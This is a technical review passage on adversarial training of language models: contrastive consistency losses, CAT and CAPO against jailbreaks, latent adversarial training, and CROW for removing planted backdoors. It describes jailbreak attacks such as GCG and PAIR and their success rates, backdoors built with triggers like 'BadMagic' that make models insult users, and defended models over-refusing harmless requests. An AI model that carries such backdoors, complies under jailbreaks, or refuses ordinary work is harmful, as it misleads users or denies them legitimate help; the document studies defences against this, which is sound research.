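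### Pulling representations together with contrastive learning

Unlike CreAT, two methods from 2021 kept the standard attack on the loss and added a training term that draws the clean and perturbed representations together. Both use contrastive learning, which trains a model to represent related examples more similarly than unrelated ones.

For a clean example with representation z and its perturbed version z′, the usual contrastive loss is

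L_ctr = −ln [ exp( S(z, z′)/T ) / sum over the other examples k of exp( S(z, z_k)/T ) ]

The sum includes z′ and the unrelated examples, called negatives. T is a temperature, and a low value makes the loss more sensitive to small differences in similarity.

Suppose there are two negatives and T = 0.1. If the similarity to z′ is 0.6 and the similarity to each negative is 0.5, the loss is 0.55. Raising the similarity to z′ to 0.9 lowers the loss to 0.04, but keeping it at 0.6 and reducing the similarity to each negative to 0.3 also lowers the loss, to 0.09. The contrastive loss can therefore fall sharply while the gap between the clean and perturbed representations stays the same, so it matches representations less strictly than a plain distance penalty does.

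It does have one advantage over a plain distance penalty. A model that gives every input the same representation makes the distance zero, the failure Altinisik and colleagues described. Here, that model's loss would be ln 3, or 1.10, which is worse than any of the cases above.

Pan, Hang and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Text Classification via Contrastive Adversarial Training*, applied this loss while fine-tuning BERT-large and RoBERTa-large. They used a one-step sign attack, but they perturbed the embedding matrix instead of the embeddings at each position, so every occurrence of a word in a batch received the same change. This worked slightly better, by 0.4 points on average for RoBERTa. They applied the contrastive loss to the final hidden state of a special token at the start of the input, which is the one the classifier reads, after passing it through a small extra network. The negatives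 were all the other clean and perturbed examples in the batch. The full objective was

L = (1 − λ)/2 · (L_clean + L_adv) + λ · L_ctr

CreAT uses a λ between 0.1 and 0.5, chosen for each task. At λ = 0.5, the contrastive term has twice the weight of each of the other two terms.

The comparisons separate the effect of the adversarial loss from that of the contrastive term. The scores are averages for RoBERTa-large, in per cent. The second column covers the hardest test questions from three datasets for identifying what a user wants from a chatbot.

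| Training | Seven GLUE tasks | Difficult chatbot requests |
|---|---|---|
| Clean loss only | 88.1 | 88.1 |
| With adversarial loss | 88.9 | 88.8 |
| With adversarial loss and contrastive term | 89.4 | 90.1 |

The contrastive term added 0.5 points on GLUE and 1.3 on the chatbot requests, where it contributed more than the adversarial loss did. It lowered the score on CoLA, the grammar task, by half a point.

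Part of the GLUE gain may come from more extensive hyperparameter tuning. Pan and colleagues tried four perturbation sizes for adversarial training alone, but up to 120 combinations of size, temperature and λ for the full method. They reported scores on GLUE's development sets. FreeLB's published average on the same tasks was also 89.4, without a consistency term. All these tests used ordinary text, and Pan and colleagues did not measure whether the clean and perturbed representations ended up closer together.

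*Adversarial Training with Contrastive Learning in NLP* contains an early and direct statement of the argument for a consistency term. The method, ATCL, perturbs one randomly chosen whole word in each sentence, with an L2 budget of 0.03. It then compares the two hidden states just before the softmax, using randomly sampled tokens from the batch as negatives. The weights are much lower than Pan and colleagues':

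L = L_clean + 0.1 · L_adv + 0.1 · L_ctr

(Both papers print the attack with a minus sign before the gradient of the loss, which would make the loss fall. Miyato and colleagues wrote the minus sign before the gradient of the right answer's log-probability, where it is correct, so this is probably a copying slip in the formula.)

The ATCL experiments trained a transformer to predict the next word and measured its perplexity on the test sets of Penn Treebank, a small collection of news text, and WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles about a hundred times as large. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and lower is better.

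| Training | WikiText-103 | Penn Treebank |
|---|---|---|
| Clean loss only | 22.42 | 36.13 |
| With adversarial loss | 21.67 | 36.46 |
| ATCL, 5 negatives | 22.59 | 32.89 |
| ATCL, 10 negatives | 21.67 | 29.08 |
| ATCL, 20 negatives | 20.61 | 36.85 |

The best ATCL result on Penn Treebank is a large improvement, equivalent to 0.22 nats per token. But with 20 negatives, the contrastive term made the model slightly worse than training on the clean loss alone, while the same setting gave the best result on WikiText-103. The proposed explanation is that Penn Treebank has fewer distinct words, so a larger random sample is more likely to include unsuitable negatives. The WikiText-103 figures for ten negatives match those for the adversarial loss to two decimal places on both the validation and test sets, which would be a surprising coincidence.

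In translation between English and German or French, the gains were smaller and less regular. The 12 ATCL results cover four translation directions, with three different numbers of negatives in each. Only five of them beat the adversarial loss alone on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, and none of those five were from French to English.

The paper's only test under attack perturbed a word near the end of a sentence and let the model continue. The continuations had an average perplexity of 8.77 with ATCL and 10.12 with the model trained on the clean loss. The paper gives no matching figure for the adversarial loss alone, so it is unknown how much of this improvement comes from the contrastive term.

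The choice of negatives matters because the loss pushes them away whether or not they differ in meaning. In later work on chat models, *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Simko and Schölkopf, 2025) separates the representations of harmless and harmful material with a triplet loss, which draws an example towards a related one and away from an unrelated one, and uses an adversarial search to find hard cases. The resulting models resisted both hostile prompts and embedding attacks better than earlier defences that work on representations. Because the loss enforces this separation as well as stability under perturbation, the improvement is not evidence for a consistency term alone.

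## CAT and CAPO: adversarial training of chat models without an explicit consistency term

Attackers often disguise a harmful request so that a chat model complies instead of refusing, which is called jailbreaking. In 2024, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues trained a model against such attacks with a method called R2D2. It uses an automated search called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) to find a string of tokens that makes the model comply when added to the request, then trains the model to refuse despite the string. The search takes thousands of passes through the model for each request.

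Xhonneux and colleagues replaced the adversarial string with a small change to the prompt's embeddings, which a few gradient steps can find. They proposed two training methods, continuous adversarial training (CAT) and continuous adversarial preference optimisation (CAPO), neither of which includes an explicit consistency term.

### What the attack looks for

Each training example has a harmful prompt x, a harmful reply ŷ and a safe reply y, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that." With e for the prompt's embeddings, the attack takes ten PGD steps to raise ln p(ŷ | e + δ), the log-probability of the harmful reply. The budget for each token, as a fraction of the average embedding size, is 0.1 for Gemma (2 billion parameters) and Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion), 0.075 for Zephyr-7B, and 0.05 for Mistral-7B and Llama 2. (The paper's appendix gives 0.3 for the CAT versions of Gemma and Phi-3-mini.)

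This attack is targeted, so it may not find the perturbation that changes the output most. Suppose a model refuses a request with probability 0.90, gives the harmful reply with probability 0.01 and says something else with probability 0.09. One perturbation changes these to 0.62, 0.30 and 0.08. Another changes them to 0.10, 0.01 and 0.89, so the model mostly produces nonsense. The KL divergence from the clean distribution is 0.31 for the first perturbation and 1.77 for the second. CAT's attack selects the first, while an attack that maximises the divergence, as in TRADES or SMART, selects the second.

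Xhonneux and colleagues did not measure the hidden states, so it is unknown whether CAT's attack moves them far. They considered attacking the safe reply as well, with perturbations that make the refusal less likely, but left this for later work because a separate attack for each reply would take more computation.

### The toward, away and utility losses

CAT trains on the perturbed prompt with two losses that R2D2 also used. The toward loss, −ln p(y | e + δ), rewards the refusal. The away loss, ln p(ŷ | e + δ), penalises the harmful reply. A model trained on these alone could learn to refuse everything, so the utility loss trains it on ordinary conversations from a dataset called UltraChat. With e_u and y_u for an ordinary prompt and its answer, the full objective is

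L = −0.5 · ln p(y | e + δ) + 0.5 · ln p(ŷ | e + δ) − ln p(y_u | e_u)

CAT trains on seven ordinary conversations for every harmful prompt. In the three-part template, the toward and away losses make up the adversarial loss. The utility loss serves as the clean loss, but on different prompts. CAT never trains on a harmful prompt without a perturbation, so its objective has no clean and perturbed outputs for the same prompt to compare.

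The away loss can fall without limit, but the toward loss cannot go below zero. Reducing the probability of the harmful reply from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 lowers the away loss by 4.6, the same amount as reducing it from near certainty to 1 in 100. In early experiments, the away loss dominated training, and the models stopped answering harmless requests. The toward loss caused similar problems.

Xhonneux and colleagues therefore set a cut-off, c, for each loss: 0.5 for the toward loss and −5 for the away loss (−7.5 for Llama 2). Once a loss ℓ falls below its cut-off, they replace it with 0.999c + 0.001ℓ. An away loss of −7 becomes −5.002, and its gradient shrinks to a thousandth, so the model gains almost nothing by lowering it further. (The printed formula flattens losses above the cut-off, but the appendix describes clamping values below it, which is what the purpose requires.)

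### CAPO and its clean reference

CAPO builds on preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one reply over another by comparing its probabilities with those of the original model. Write M for a model's margin, the logarithm of the odds of the safe reply against the harmful one:

M(θ, e) = ln p(y | e) − ln p(ŷ | e), computed with parameters θ

CAT's toward and away losses together push up M(θ, e + δ), the margin under attack. CAPO subtracts the margin of the original model, with parameters θ₀, on the unperturbed prompt:

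h = M(θ, e + δ) − M(θ₀, e)

L = average over harmful prompts of ( h − 1/(2β) )²

The loss is smallest when the margin under attack exceeds the original clean margin by 1/(2β). With β = 0.25, the value for Gemma and Phi-3-mini in the table of settings, this is 2 nats. (The paper prints a minus sign in front of the average, which would push h away from its target. The sign is right for a related loss that training maximises, so it is probably left over from that.)

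Suppose the original model favours the refusal by 20 to 1 on the clean prompt, a margin of 3.0. During training, the attack reduces the odds to 1 to 2, a margin of −0.7. Then h is −3.7 and the loss is about 32. If training restores the margin to 3.0, the loss is still 4. It reaches zero only at a margin of 5.0, when the model favours the refusal by about 148 to 1 under attack.

CAPO needs no cut-offs because its squared loss has a finite target, and it uses no utility data. Xhonneux and colleagues argue that the loss implicitly limits the KL divergence from the original model and so keeps the model from refusing everything. But the loss involves only two replies to each harmful prompt, so any effect on harmless prompts is indirect.

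### Why the reference stays unperturbed

Xhonneux and colleagues also tried computing the original model's probabilities on the perturbed prompt, but training became unstable. They suspect that the original model's probabilities on the clean prompt are roughly the desired ones, and that an attack spoils them. In the example above, if the attack lowered the original model's margin from 3.0 to −2.0, the trained model's target margin would fall from 5.0 to 0, which means even odds of refusing or complying. The target would also change with every new perturbation, whereas the clean prompt gives a fixed target that can be computed once in advance.

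CAPO is a little like a consistency method because it compares a perturbed output with a clean one and lets gradients flow only through the perturbed side. As β grows, 1/(2β) shrinks towards zero and the loss approaches the squared difference between the perturbed and clean margins. But at the settings used, CAPO rewards the model for being more inclined to refuse under attack than the original model was without an attack.

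The comparison is also much narrower than a KL penalty, because it reduces each output to a single number, the log-probability margin between the refusal and the harmful reply. Probabilities of 0.95 for the refusal and 0.0064 for the harmful reply give a margin of 5.0. So do probabilities of 0.0095 and 0.000064, where nearly all the probability has gone to other replies. CAPO's loss is the same in both cases, while a KL penalty would be large in at least one of them. Because the reference comes from the original model, CAPO does not constrain how the trained model responds to the clean prompt. It does not compare hidden states either.

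### Robustness to attacks in text

Xhonneux and colleagues tested whether robustness to embedding perturbations carried over to three text attacks, GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR. AutoDAN and PAIR produce more natural prompts than GCG, and PAIR does this by using another language model to rewrite the request. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded and the percentage of harmless requests answered. MT-Bench scores the quality of conversational answers out of 10.

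| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless requests answered | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 25 | 12.5 | 40 | 97.5 | 8.14 |
| with CAT | 5 | 2.5 | 40 | 65 | 7.39 |
| with CAPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 7.53 |
| Gemma | 70 | 12.5 | 27.5 | 100 | 5.76 |
| with CAT | 5 | 5 | 15 | 100 | 4.64 |
| with CAPO | 17.5 | 5 | 12.5 | 100 | 4.58 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.5 | 65 | 90 | 100 | 6.74 |
| with CAT | 17.5 | 0 | 77.5 | 100 | 5.81 |
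| Zephyr-7B | 75 | 60 | 87.5 | 100 | 7.28 |
| with CAT | 5 | 0 | 10 | 99 | 5.51 |
| with R2D2 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 42.5 | 5.74 |
| Llama 2 | 42.5 | 10 | 0 | 97.5 | 6.27 |
| with CAT | 5 | 0 | 0 | 95 | 6.04 |

(The paper's table labels the Zephyr model as CAPO, but its text and settings describe it as CAT.)

Embedding training therefore protects chat models against many text attacks, whereas Altinisik and colleagues found almost no benefit for BERT. The protection comes from the perturbations. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained with CAPO's loss but no perturbations, GCG's success rate changed by only 2.5 percentage points, or one of the 40 test prompts. On Gemma, a single attack step worked about as well as ten, lowering GCG's success rate by 62.5 points, though it lowered utility benchmark scores slightly more.

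They also checked for gradient masking by removing the limit on the perturbation. The embedding attack then broke every model, as it should if the gradients are informative. PAIR provides another check because it does not use the defended model's gradients. It still succeeded on 40% of prompts against Phi-3-mini with CAT and 77.5% against Mistral-7B with CAT. CAPO stopped all three attacks on Phi-3-mini, but an attack that fills the prompt with examples of compliance still succeeded 17.5% of the time.

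Xhonneux and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under the embedding attack and its loss under GCG, and conclude that the embedding attack is a reliable proxy for text attacks. However, their p-value of 0.0075 fits a sample of only four models, all versions of Gemma.

CAT did worse in later tests that used more attacks. *MIXAT* (2025), which introduces a rival method, tries seven attacks on each harmful request, including simply asking, and counts a success if any of them works. At least one attack worked on 70% of requests to the released Zephyr model trained with CAT, and on 77.5% of requests to the one trained with R2D2. PAIR alone succeeded on 42.5% of requests to the CAT model, compared with the 10% that Xhonneux and colleagues reported. For CAT versions of Llama 3 and two Qwen2.5 models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, at least one attack worked on between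 82.5% and 92.5% of requests.

### How much computation CAT and CAPO save

Training CAPO took about 553,000 forward and backward passes in total, 299 times fewer than the 166 million for R2D2. CAT needed 234,000, about 700 times fewer than R2D2. Finding one adversarial example took 20 passes, compared with 2,570 for R2D2.

The saving in money is much smaller but still large. *MIXAT* estimates that training Zephyr-7B costs $192 with R2D2 and $20 with CAT. An explicit consistency term would use up little of that saving. At each training step, it would add a forward pass on the clean prompt to the 20 passes for the attack, plus a backward pass if gradients flow through the clean side.

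### Refusals of harmless requests

A model can become robust by refusing everything, so Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless requests, such as "Tell me a story", in the same commanding style as the harmful training prompts. The R2D2 model answered only 42.5% of them. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", and it likewise refused a command for bomb-making instructions but answered the polite version. The model had apparently learned to refuse a style of request as well as harmful content.

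Standard benchmarks did not reveal this problem because they do not use the chat template, the formatting that marks text as a conversation. When Xhonneux and colleagues put 5,700 questions from the knowledge test MMLU into the template, the R2D2 model refused 308. After CAT training, Zephyr refused 217, and Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B refused 20 each. After CAPO training, Phi-3-mini refused two and Gemma refused none.

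The evidence favours CAPO over CAT here, but it comes from only two small models, and the 40 requests are an easy test. XSTest is a harder one, with 250 harmless requests that look dangerous. *MIXAT* reports that the undefended Zephyr model answered 98.8% of them, the released CAT model 50.8% and the R2D2 model 33.6%.

### How the budget and β change the trade-off

Xhonneux and colleagues trained seven Gemma models with CAPO, varying ε from 0.00125 to 0.3 and β from 0 to 0.5. They measured robustness by GCG's loss (a higher loss means a less successful attack) and utility by MMLU score. The results ranged from models that were very robust but useless to models that were slightly more useful than the undefended model but less robust.

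At β = 0.5, the formula requires the margin under attack to exceed the original clean margin by 1 nat, and this required excess grows without limit as β approaches zero. Lowering β from 0.5 to the bottom of the range raised GCG's loss from 0.8 to 6.1 and reduced the MMLU score from about 0.38 to 0.25.

The paper's main text and appendix give opposite effects for ε. According to the main text, a larger ε makes the model more robust and less useful, which is the expected pattern. In the appendix, raising ε from 0.0125 to 0.1 reduced GCG's loss from 14.9 to almost zero and raised the MMLU score from 0 to 0.39. The appendix probably has the order reversed, since 0.39 is the undefended model's score.

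### What an explicit penalty might add

CAT and CAPO show that a chat model can become much more robust without a consistency term. Xhonneux and colleagues never trained the same model with and without one, so their results leave open whether adding one would help. They wanted to know whether robustness to embedding perturbations extends to text attacks. With limited computing power, they prioritized that question over tuning, and CAT already has five weights and cut-offs to set.

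CAT trains every attacked prompt towards the same short refusal, which leaves open whether the model represents the attacked request as it represents the plain one, an ambiguity that Easley and Farquhar describe. A penalty on differences between the hidden states for the two requests would favour a shared representation, which might generalise better to unfamiliar attacks.

A penalty on harmless prompts might also reduce unnecessary refusals. CAT perturbs only harmful prompts, so its losses do not discourage a model from answering a harmless request but refusing a slightly changed version of it. A KL penalty between the model's outputs on the two versions would discourage this.

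On harmful prompts, a consistency term can only make the perturbed response as good as the clean one. Undefended Mistral-7B complies with most plainly worded harmful requests, so matching its perturbed output to its clean output would train it to comply under attack too. Training would still need the toward loss or a reference model that already refuses. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) takes the second approach. It treats jailbreaks as a failure of invariance and trains a model to answer disguised requests with the refusal it already gives to the plain ones. This is close to BCT and ACT, which match a model's outputs or activations across paired prompts.

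### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training perturbs the hidden states inside the model instead of the embeddings. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) used untargeted perturbations to protect models against failures that their training data did not include. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) targeted specific harmful replies, as CAT does. It perturbed the hidden states of the prompt's tokens at four layers spread through the network, each with its own L2 budget.

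On Llama 3, an attack that starts the model's reply for it succeeded 13.5% of the time after ordinary refusal training and 6.8% after a version that added both embedding and latent perturbations. With the added perturbations, PAIR's success rate fell from 14.3% to 3.3%, and the MMLU score fell from 0.639 to 0.613. Because both kinds of perturbation were added together, this comparison does not isolate the effect of the latent ones.

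Latent training perturbs hidden states directly and teaches the later layers to answer correctly anyway, but it does not penalise the gap between clean and perturbed states. Sheshadri and colleagues added a KL penalty in the Llama 3 experiments, but it compares the trained model with the original on the same harmless prompts. Like SMART's proximal term, this penalty limits how much training changes the model, but it does not limit how much a perturbation changes the output.

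He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, studied a form of adversarial training that takes less computation, for language models used as classifiers. Its objective is the clean loss plus a weighted adversarial loss, again with no consistency term. They trained only a small add-on that corrects the hidden states at one layer. Correcting only the last token was not enough, because attention carried perturbations from earlier tokens into later layers. A consistency term that compares only the last token's hidden state at a middle layer could miss those perturbations too. Their full method cut the computation per training step by 29.6% on average, but lost some robustness.

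### ER-CAT: evening out the embedding matrix

Later work on CAT mostly added something other than a consistency term. Fu and Wang set out to explain why perturbing embeddings protects against attacks in text. They analysed a simplified transformer with linear attention that reads N example pairs from a linear rule and predicts the answer for a new input. At test time, an attacker can change the last M examples by up to ρ each. Under several assumptions, the expected error under attack is at most

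O( (1 + Mρ²/N²) · (sum of σᵢ⁴) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) ) + O(1)

where σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, σ_min is the smallest of them, and ε is the embedding budget during training. O(·) hides constant factors. The bound falls as ε grows, which is their explanation of how training on embeddings can protect against changes to the input itself.

By the same formula, the trained model's prediction tends to zero for every input as ε grows without limit. No attack can then change the prediction, but the model is useless, much like a chat model that refuses everything. The formula doesn't show this loss of usefulness separately because it is included in the O(1) term.

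The bound also favours singular values that are neither very large nor very small. With ε = 1 and singular values of 1 and 3, the fraction in the bound is 82/2 = 41. With two singular values of 2, which have the same average, it is 32/17, or about 1.9. Fu and Wang's method, ER-CAT, therefore adds a penalty on the spread of the singular values around their mean σ̄:

L = L_CAT + β · sum over i of (σᵢ − σ̄)²

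This β is unrelated to the β in CAPO. The penalty depends only on the embedding matrix, so it does not compare outputs or hidden states for two inputs.

Fu and Wang compared ER-CAT with CAT on six models and six attacks. ER-CAT had a lower attack success rate in 18 of the 36 comparisons, a higher one in 13, and the same one in five. Its clearest gain was on Llama 2, where it reduced GCG's success rate from 23.6% to 15.6% and PAIR's from 13.4% to 4.6%. To measure usefulness, they had a judge compare each model's answers with those of an older model, Davinci003. Vicuna-7B's win rate rose from 36.7% with CAT to 65.1% with ER-CAT, and Mistral-7B's rose from 15.8% to 29.1%, but the other four models' win rates fell.

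These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the penalty, because Fu and Wang also reduced the weight on the adversarial loss from 0.5 for CAT to 0.1 for ER-CAT. Lowering that weight alone could make a model more useful and less robust, as happened with Vicuna. Varying β between 0.2 and 1.0 produced no clear trend. Fu and Wang suggest this is because the optimiser rescales gradients, which cancels much of the change in weight.

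### WARDEN: more weight on the hardest examples

CAT and CAPO average the adversarial loss over training examples, so a few prompts that still break the model can have little effect. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, replaced the average with a worst case. Their method, WARDEN, minimises the loss under the least favourable reweighting of the examples, subject to a limit r on the KL divergence between the new weights and equal weights. With ℓᵢ for the adversarial loss on example i, this becomes

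L = λr + (λ + κ) · ln( average over i of exp(ℓᵢ / (λ + κ)) )

κ is a small constant for numerical stability, and λ controls how sharply training concentrates on hard examples. In effect, each example has a weight proportional to exp(ℓᵢ/(λ + κ)). If four examples have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 4, the hard one has 87% of the weight when λ + κ = 1 and 31% when λ + κ = 10, compared with 25% under equal weighting. S²R² uses the same smooth maximum over the segments of a summary. WARDEN either learns λ along with the model or solves for the best value at each step, and solving for it worked better with CAPO on Mistral-7B.

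Robustness improved most where the original method had left models most vulnerable. For Mistral-7B with CAPO, the average success rate of four kinds of attack fell from 44.1% to 20.6%, with little change in utility. For Zephyr with CAPO, it fell from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the share of harmless requests answered also fell, from 97.5% to 47.5%, so some of the extra robustness came from refusing more requests. For Mistral-7B with CAT, the average attack success rate fell from 10.0% to about 5.7%.

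WARDEN's smaller gains are hard to distinguish from chance. On Llama 3, the released CAT model had an average attack success rate of 1.25%, while the version Zhang, Birrell and colleagues retrained had 6.25%. Many of WARDEN's improvements are no larger than this difference between two runs of the same method. They also left out PAIR, the attack that CAT handled least well.

### DAT and MixAT: a wider range of prompts

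A small region around each training prompt does not cover all the ways someone might phrase a harmful request. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, point out that models trained with embedding attacks still fail when someone translates a request or puts it in the past tense. Their method, DAT, uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in a prompt to suit a given reply, to generate varied prompts for each harmful reply. It then applies CAT's attack to them:

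L = average over generated prompts of ( maximum over δ of L_adv(e + δ) ) + λ · KL( original model ‖ trained model ), on harmless prompts

The KL term resembles a consistency term, but it compares two models on the same unperturbed prompt, as the KL term in latent adversarial training does. DAT also drops CAT's cut-offs, which Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues found improved robustness, and limits the attack only by its number of steps.

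They justify the generated prompts with a bound. If every loss lies between 0 and M, and the generator's prompts for a given reply differ from real ones by at most η on average (in total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1), then the average worst-case loss on generated prompts is within 2Mη of the loss on real prompts. The bound is informative only if η is small, since at η = 0.5 it equals M, the largest difference possible.

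They then tested each defence on 100 harmful requests and counted a request as broken if any of five attacks succeeded. On Llama 3, the attacks broke 88% of requests with CAT, 94% with latent adversarial training and 36% with DAT. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the attacks broke 93% with CAT and 18% with DAT. Training Llama 3 on the generated prompts without embedding perturbations left 88% of requests broken, so DAT's advantage depends on both the prompts and the perturbations.

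Almost all of CAT's failures came from one attack, which generates prompts with a diffusion model much as DAT's training does. The other four attacks succeeded at most 13% of the time against CAT on Llama 3, and DAT was not consistently better against them. The test requests came from a different collection, so DAT had not simply memorised them, but the attack's similarity to its training still favours DAT in this comparison. On Llama 3, both methods answered 46.4% of XSTest's harmless requests, compared with 66% for the undefended model.

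MixAT widens the training data with paraphrases. Half the time, it replaces the harmful prompt x with a persuasive rewording x′ before attacking the embeddings, so the set of possible perturbed inputs becomes

{ e(x′) + δ : x′ is a rewording of x, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

MixAT uses the same losses as CAT. It trains the model to refuse both the plain prompt and its rewordings, which encourages consistent behaviour without directly comparing outputs or hidden states.

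*MIXAT* reports large gains on the measure that counts a request as broken if any of seven attacks succeeds:

| Model | CAT | MixAT | XSTest requests answered, CAT | XSTest requests answered, MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 67.5 | 15.0 | 50.0 | 74.0 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 82.5 | 25.0 | 48.4 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5 (14B) | 92.5 | 15.0 | 52.4 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5 (32B) | 82.5 | 7.5 | 42.0 | 47.2 |

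(All figures are percentages, and the CAT models are retrained versions.)

These gains, unlike DAT's advantage, extend to attacks of a different kind from the training data. On Zephyr, PAIR's success rate fell from 55% to zero. Neither ingredient was enough alone. Training on rewordings without embedding perturbations still let attacks succeed on 77.5% of requests on Zephyr. Training on both, but never in the same input, lowered this to 22.5%, compared with 15% for MixAT (the paper's text gives 12.5%). With 40 test requests, the gap between 15% and 22.5% is three requests, so most of the benefit seems to come from including both kinds of input.

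## CROW: matching neighbouring layers under perturbed embeddings

CAT and CAPO train on perturbed embeddings without penalising changes in the hidden states. CROW (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2024) does penalise differences between hidden states under a perturbation, but it compares each layer with the next rather than the perturbed input with the clean one. It also has a different purpose, removing backdoors.

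A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model by poisoning its training data. The poisoned examples pair a trigger, such as an odd word, with the response the attacker wants, and the trained model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, built one by training the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on 500 ordinary prompts and 500 prompts that contained the word "BadMagic" and had the reply "You are stupid!". The model then insulted the user on every test prompt with the trigger and on 2.5% of those without it. The trigger can also be a topic, and Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, study models that give slanted answers whenever a prompt concerns a chosen one.

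Backdoors are most dangerous in models that people download without seeing the training data. CROW is meant for a user of such a model who does not know the trigger, has no clean copy to compare with, and has only a few ordinary examples to train on.

### What triggers do to the layers

According to Min and colleagues, a token's hidden state in a clean model changes direction gradually from one layer to the next. In a backdoored model, a trigger makes some of these changes abrupt. CROW trains the model to make the changes gradual again, on the theory that the backdoor needs the abrupt ones to work.

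*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) supports part of this picture. Lin and colleagues planted a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B and used t-SNE to plot the last token's hidden states in two dimensions. In the final layer, prompts with the trigger formed clusters well apart from the ordinary prompts. In the middle layers, such as layer 17, triggered prompts followed complicated patterns that Lin and colleagues found hard to describe systematically. t-SNE distorts distances, and the plots do not measure similarity between layers. They show that triggers move hidden states, but not that the movement always appears as a jump between neighbouring layers.

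### The algorithm

Write h(l) for a token's hidden state after layer l. CROW's consistency loss is the cosine distance between neighbouring layers:

L_cons = average over tokens and layers of [ 1 − cos( h(l), h(l−1) ) ]

Suppose a token's hidden states after three successive layers are (1, 0), (0.96, 0.28) and (0.8, 0.6). The cosine similarities between neighbouring layers are 0.96 and 0.936, so the loss is 0.052. If a trigger changes the last two states to (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), the similarities fall to 0.8 and 0.6 and the loss rises to 0.3.

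Each training step starts from an ordinary prompt and reply. CROW computes L_cons on the clean embeddings e, along with its gradient, and takes one FGSM step that makes the layers less alike:

δ = ε · sign(gradient of L_cons with respect to e)

It then runs the model on e + δ and computes the consistency loss again. The parameters are updated to reduce

L = L_LM(e) + α · L_cons(e + δ)

L_LM is the standard next-word loss on the clean input. In the three-part template, the clean loss has a weight of 1, the adversarial loss 0 and the consistency term α, as in TRADES and SMART. The attack maximises the inconsistency between neighbouring layers, so it needs no label. It also needs no random start, because neighbouring layers already differ at the clean input and the first gradient gives a usable direction. By contrast, the penalties in TRADES and CreAT have a gradient of zero at the clean input.

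Min and colleagues use a large perturbation, setting ε to 0.1 for each number in the embeddings, 10,000 times SMART's limit. For a token whose embedding has 4,096 numbers, the sign step has an L2 length of 6.4.

A model whose layers all return their input unchanged would have a consistency loss of zero but be useless. As in Altinisik and colleagues' one-parameter example, training needs the clean loss to prevent this outcome. Layers are meant to transform hidden states, so a heavy penalty on transformation can be expected to reduce the model's ability somewhat.

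### What the perturbation contributes

Min and colleagues tested CROW against six attacks on five models (the 7 and 13 billion parameter versions of Llama 2 and CodeLlama, and Mistral-7B). The planted behaviours were negative or insulting replies, refusals of ordinary requests, and unwanted code inserted into programs. Training used 100 clean examples and took less than four minutes.

Against BadNets, an attack that uses a fixed trigger word, CROW lowered the attack success rate on the insult task from 65% to 0.53%, but on the refusal task the rate was still 19.63%. According to the main text, raising α, the weight on the consistency term, by 1 solved this. The appendix lists α = 11 for refusal and 5.5 for everything else, so the starting value is unclear. Either way, the right weight depends on the planted behaviour, which a defender who has not found the backdoor does not know.

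Min and colleagues varied ε and α and chose 0.1 and 5.5 as a compromise between removing backdoors and keeping the models helpful. They report that CROW does both. They also compared similarity measures and kept cosine similarity. One argument for it is that residual connections keep adding to the hidden state, which tends to grow longer from layer to layer. A squared distance would penalise that growth even in healthy models, while cosine similarity doesn't depend on vector length.

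The most useful ablation for the argument about consistency terms keeps the layer comparison but drops the perturbation, so the loss becomes L_LM(e) + α · L_cons(e). The table gives the attack success rate in per cent. Virtual prompt injection (VPI) trains a model to act as if certain prompts contained an extra hidden instruction.

| Backdoor | Without perturbation | With perturbation |
|---|---|---|
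| BadNets, insults | 1.59 | 0.53 |
| BadNets, refusal | 48.97 | 19.63 |
| VPI, refusal | 13.33 | 0.50 |

On refusal, the perturbation removed most of the backdoor behaviour that the layer comparison alone had left. On insults, the comparison alone removed nearly all of it. So the penalty and the perturbation both matter, and the perturbation matters more for backdoors that are harder to remove. This is plausibly because the penalty has little to correct on clean text. The 100 training examples do not contain the trigger, and the model's hidden states already change smoothly from layer to layer on them. The attack produces abrupt transitions that the penalty can correct, and some of these may use the same mechanisms as the trigger. This resembles the conclusion from CreAT, where a penalty on the hidden states would have provided almost no training signal unless the attack moved them.

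Another variant compared the clean and perturbed inputs only at the embedding level, instead of comparing layers. It left the attack success rate on the BadNets refusal task at 98%. This is only weak evidence against comparing clean and perturbed states in general, because the embeddings come before the layers where the backdoor operates.

### Tests on newer models

Kim, Lampos and Drayson compared CROW with their own method, NEEDLE, on the 4-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen3. They also fine-tuned each model on the same 100 clean examples with the ordinary loss, which gives a rough comparison with and without the consistency term. The "Sleeper" trigger is the phrase "Current year: 2024" (2027 for code) at the start of the prompt. The figures are attack success rates in per cent, all at least 97.5% without a defence.

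| Backdoor | Gemma, ordinary fine-tuning | Gemma, CROW | Qwen, ordinary fine-tuning | Qwen, CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults, BadNets | 22.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 10.5 |
| Insults, Sleeper | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
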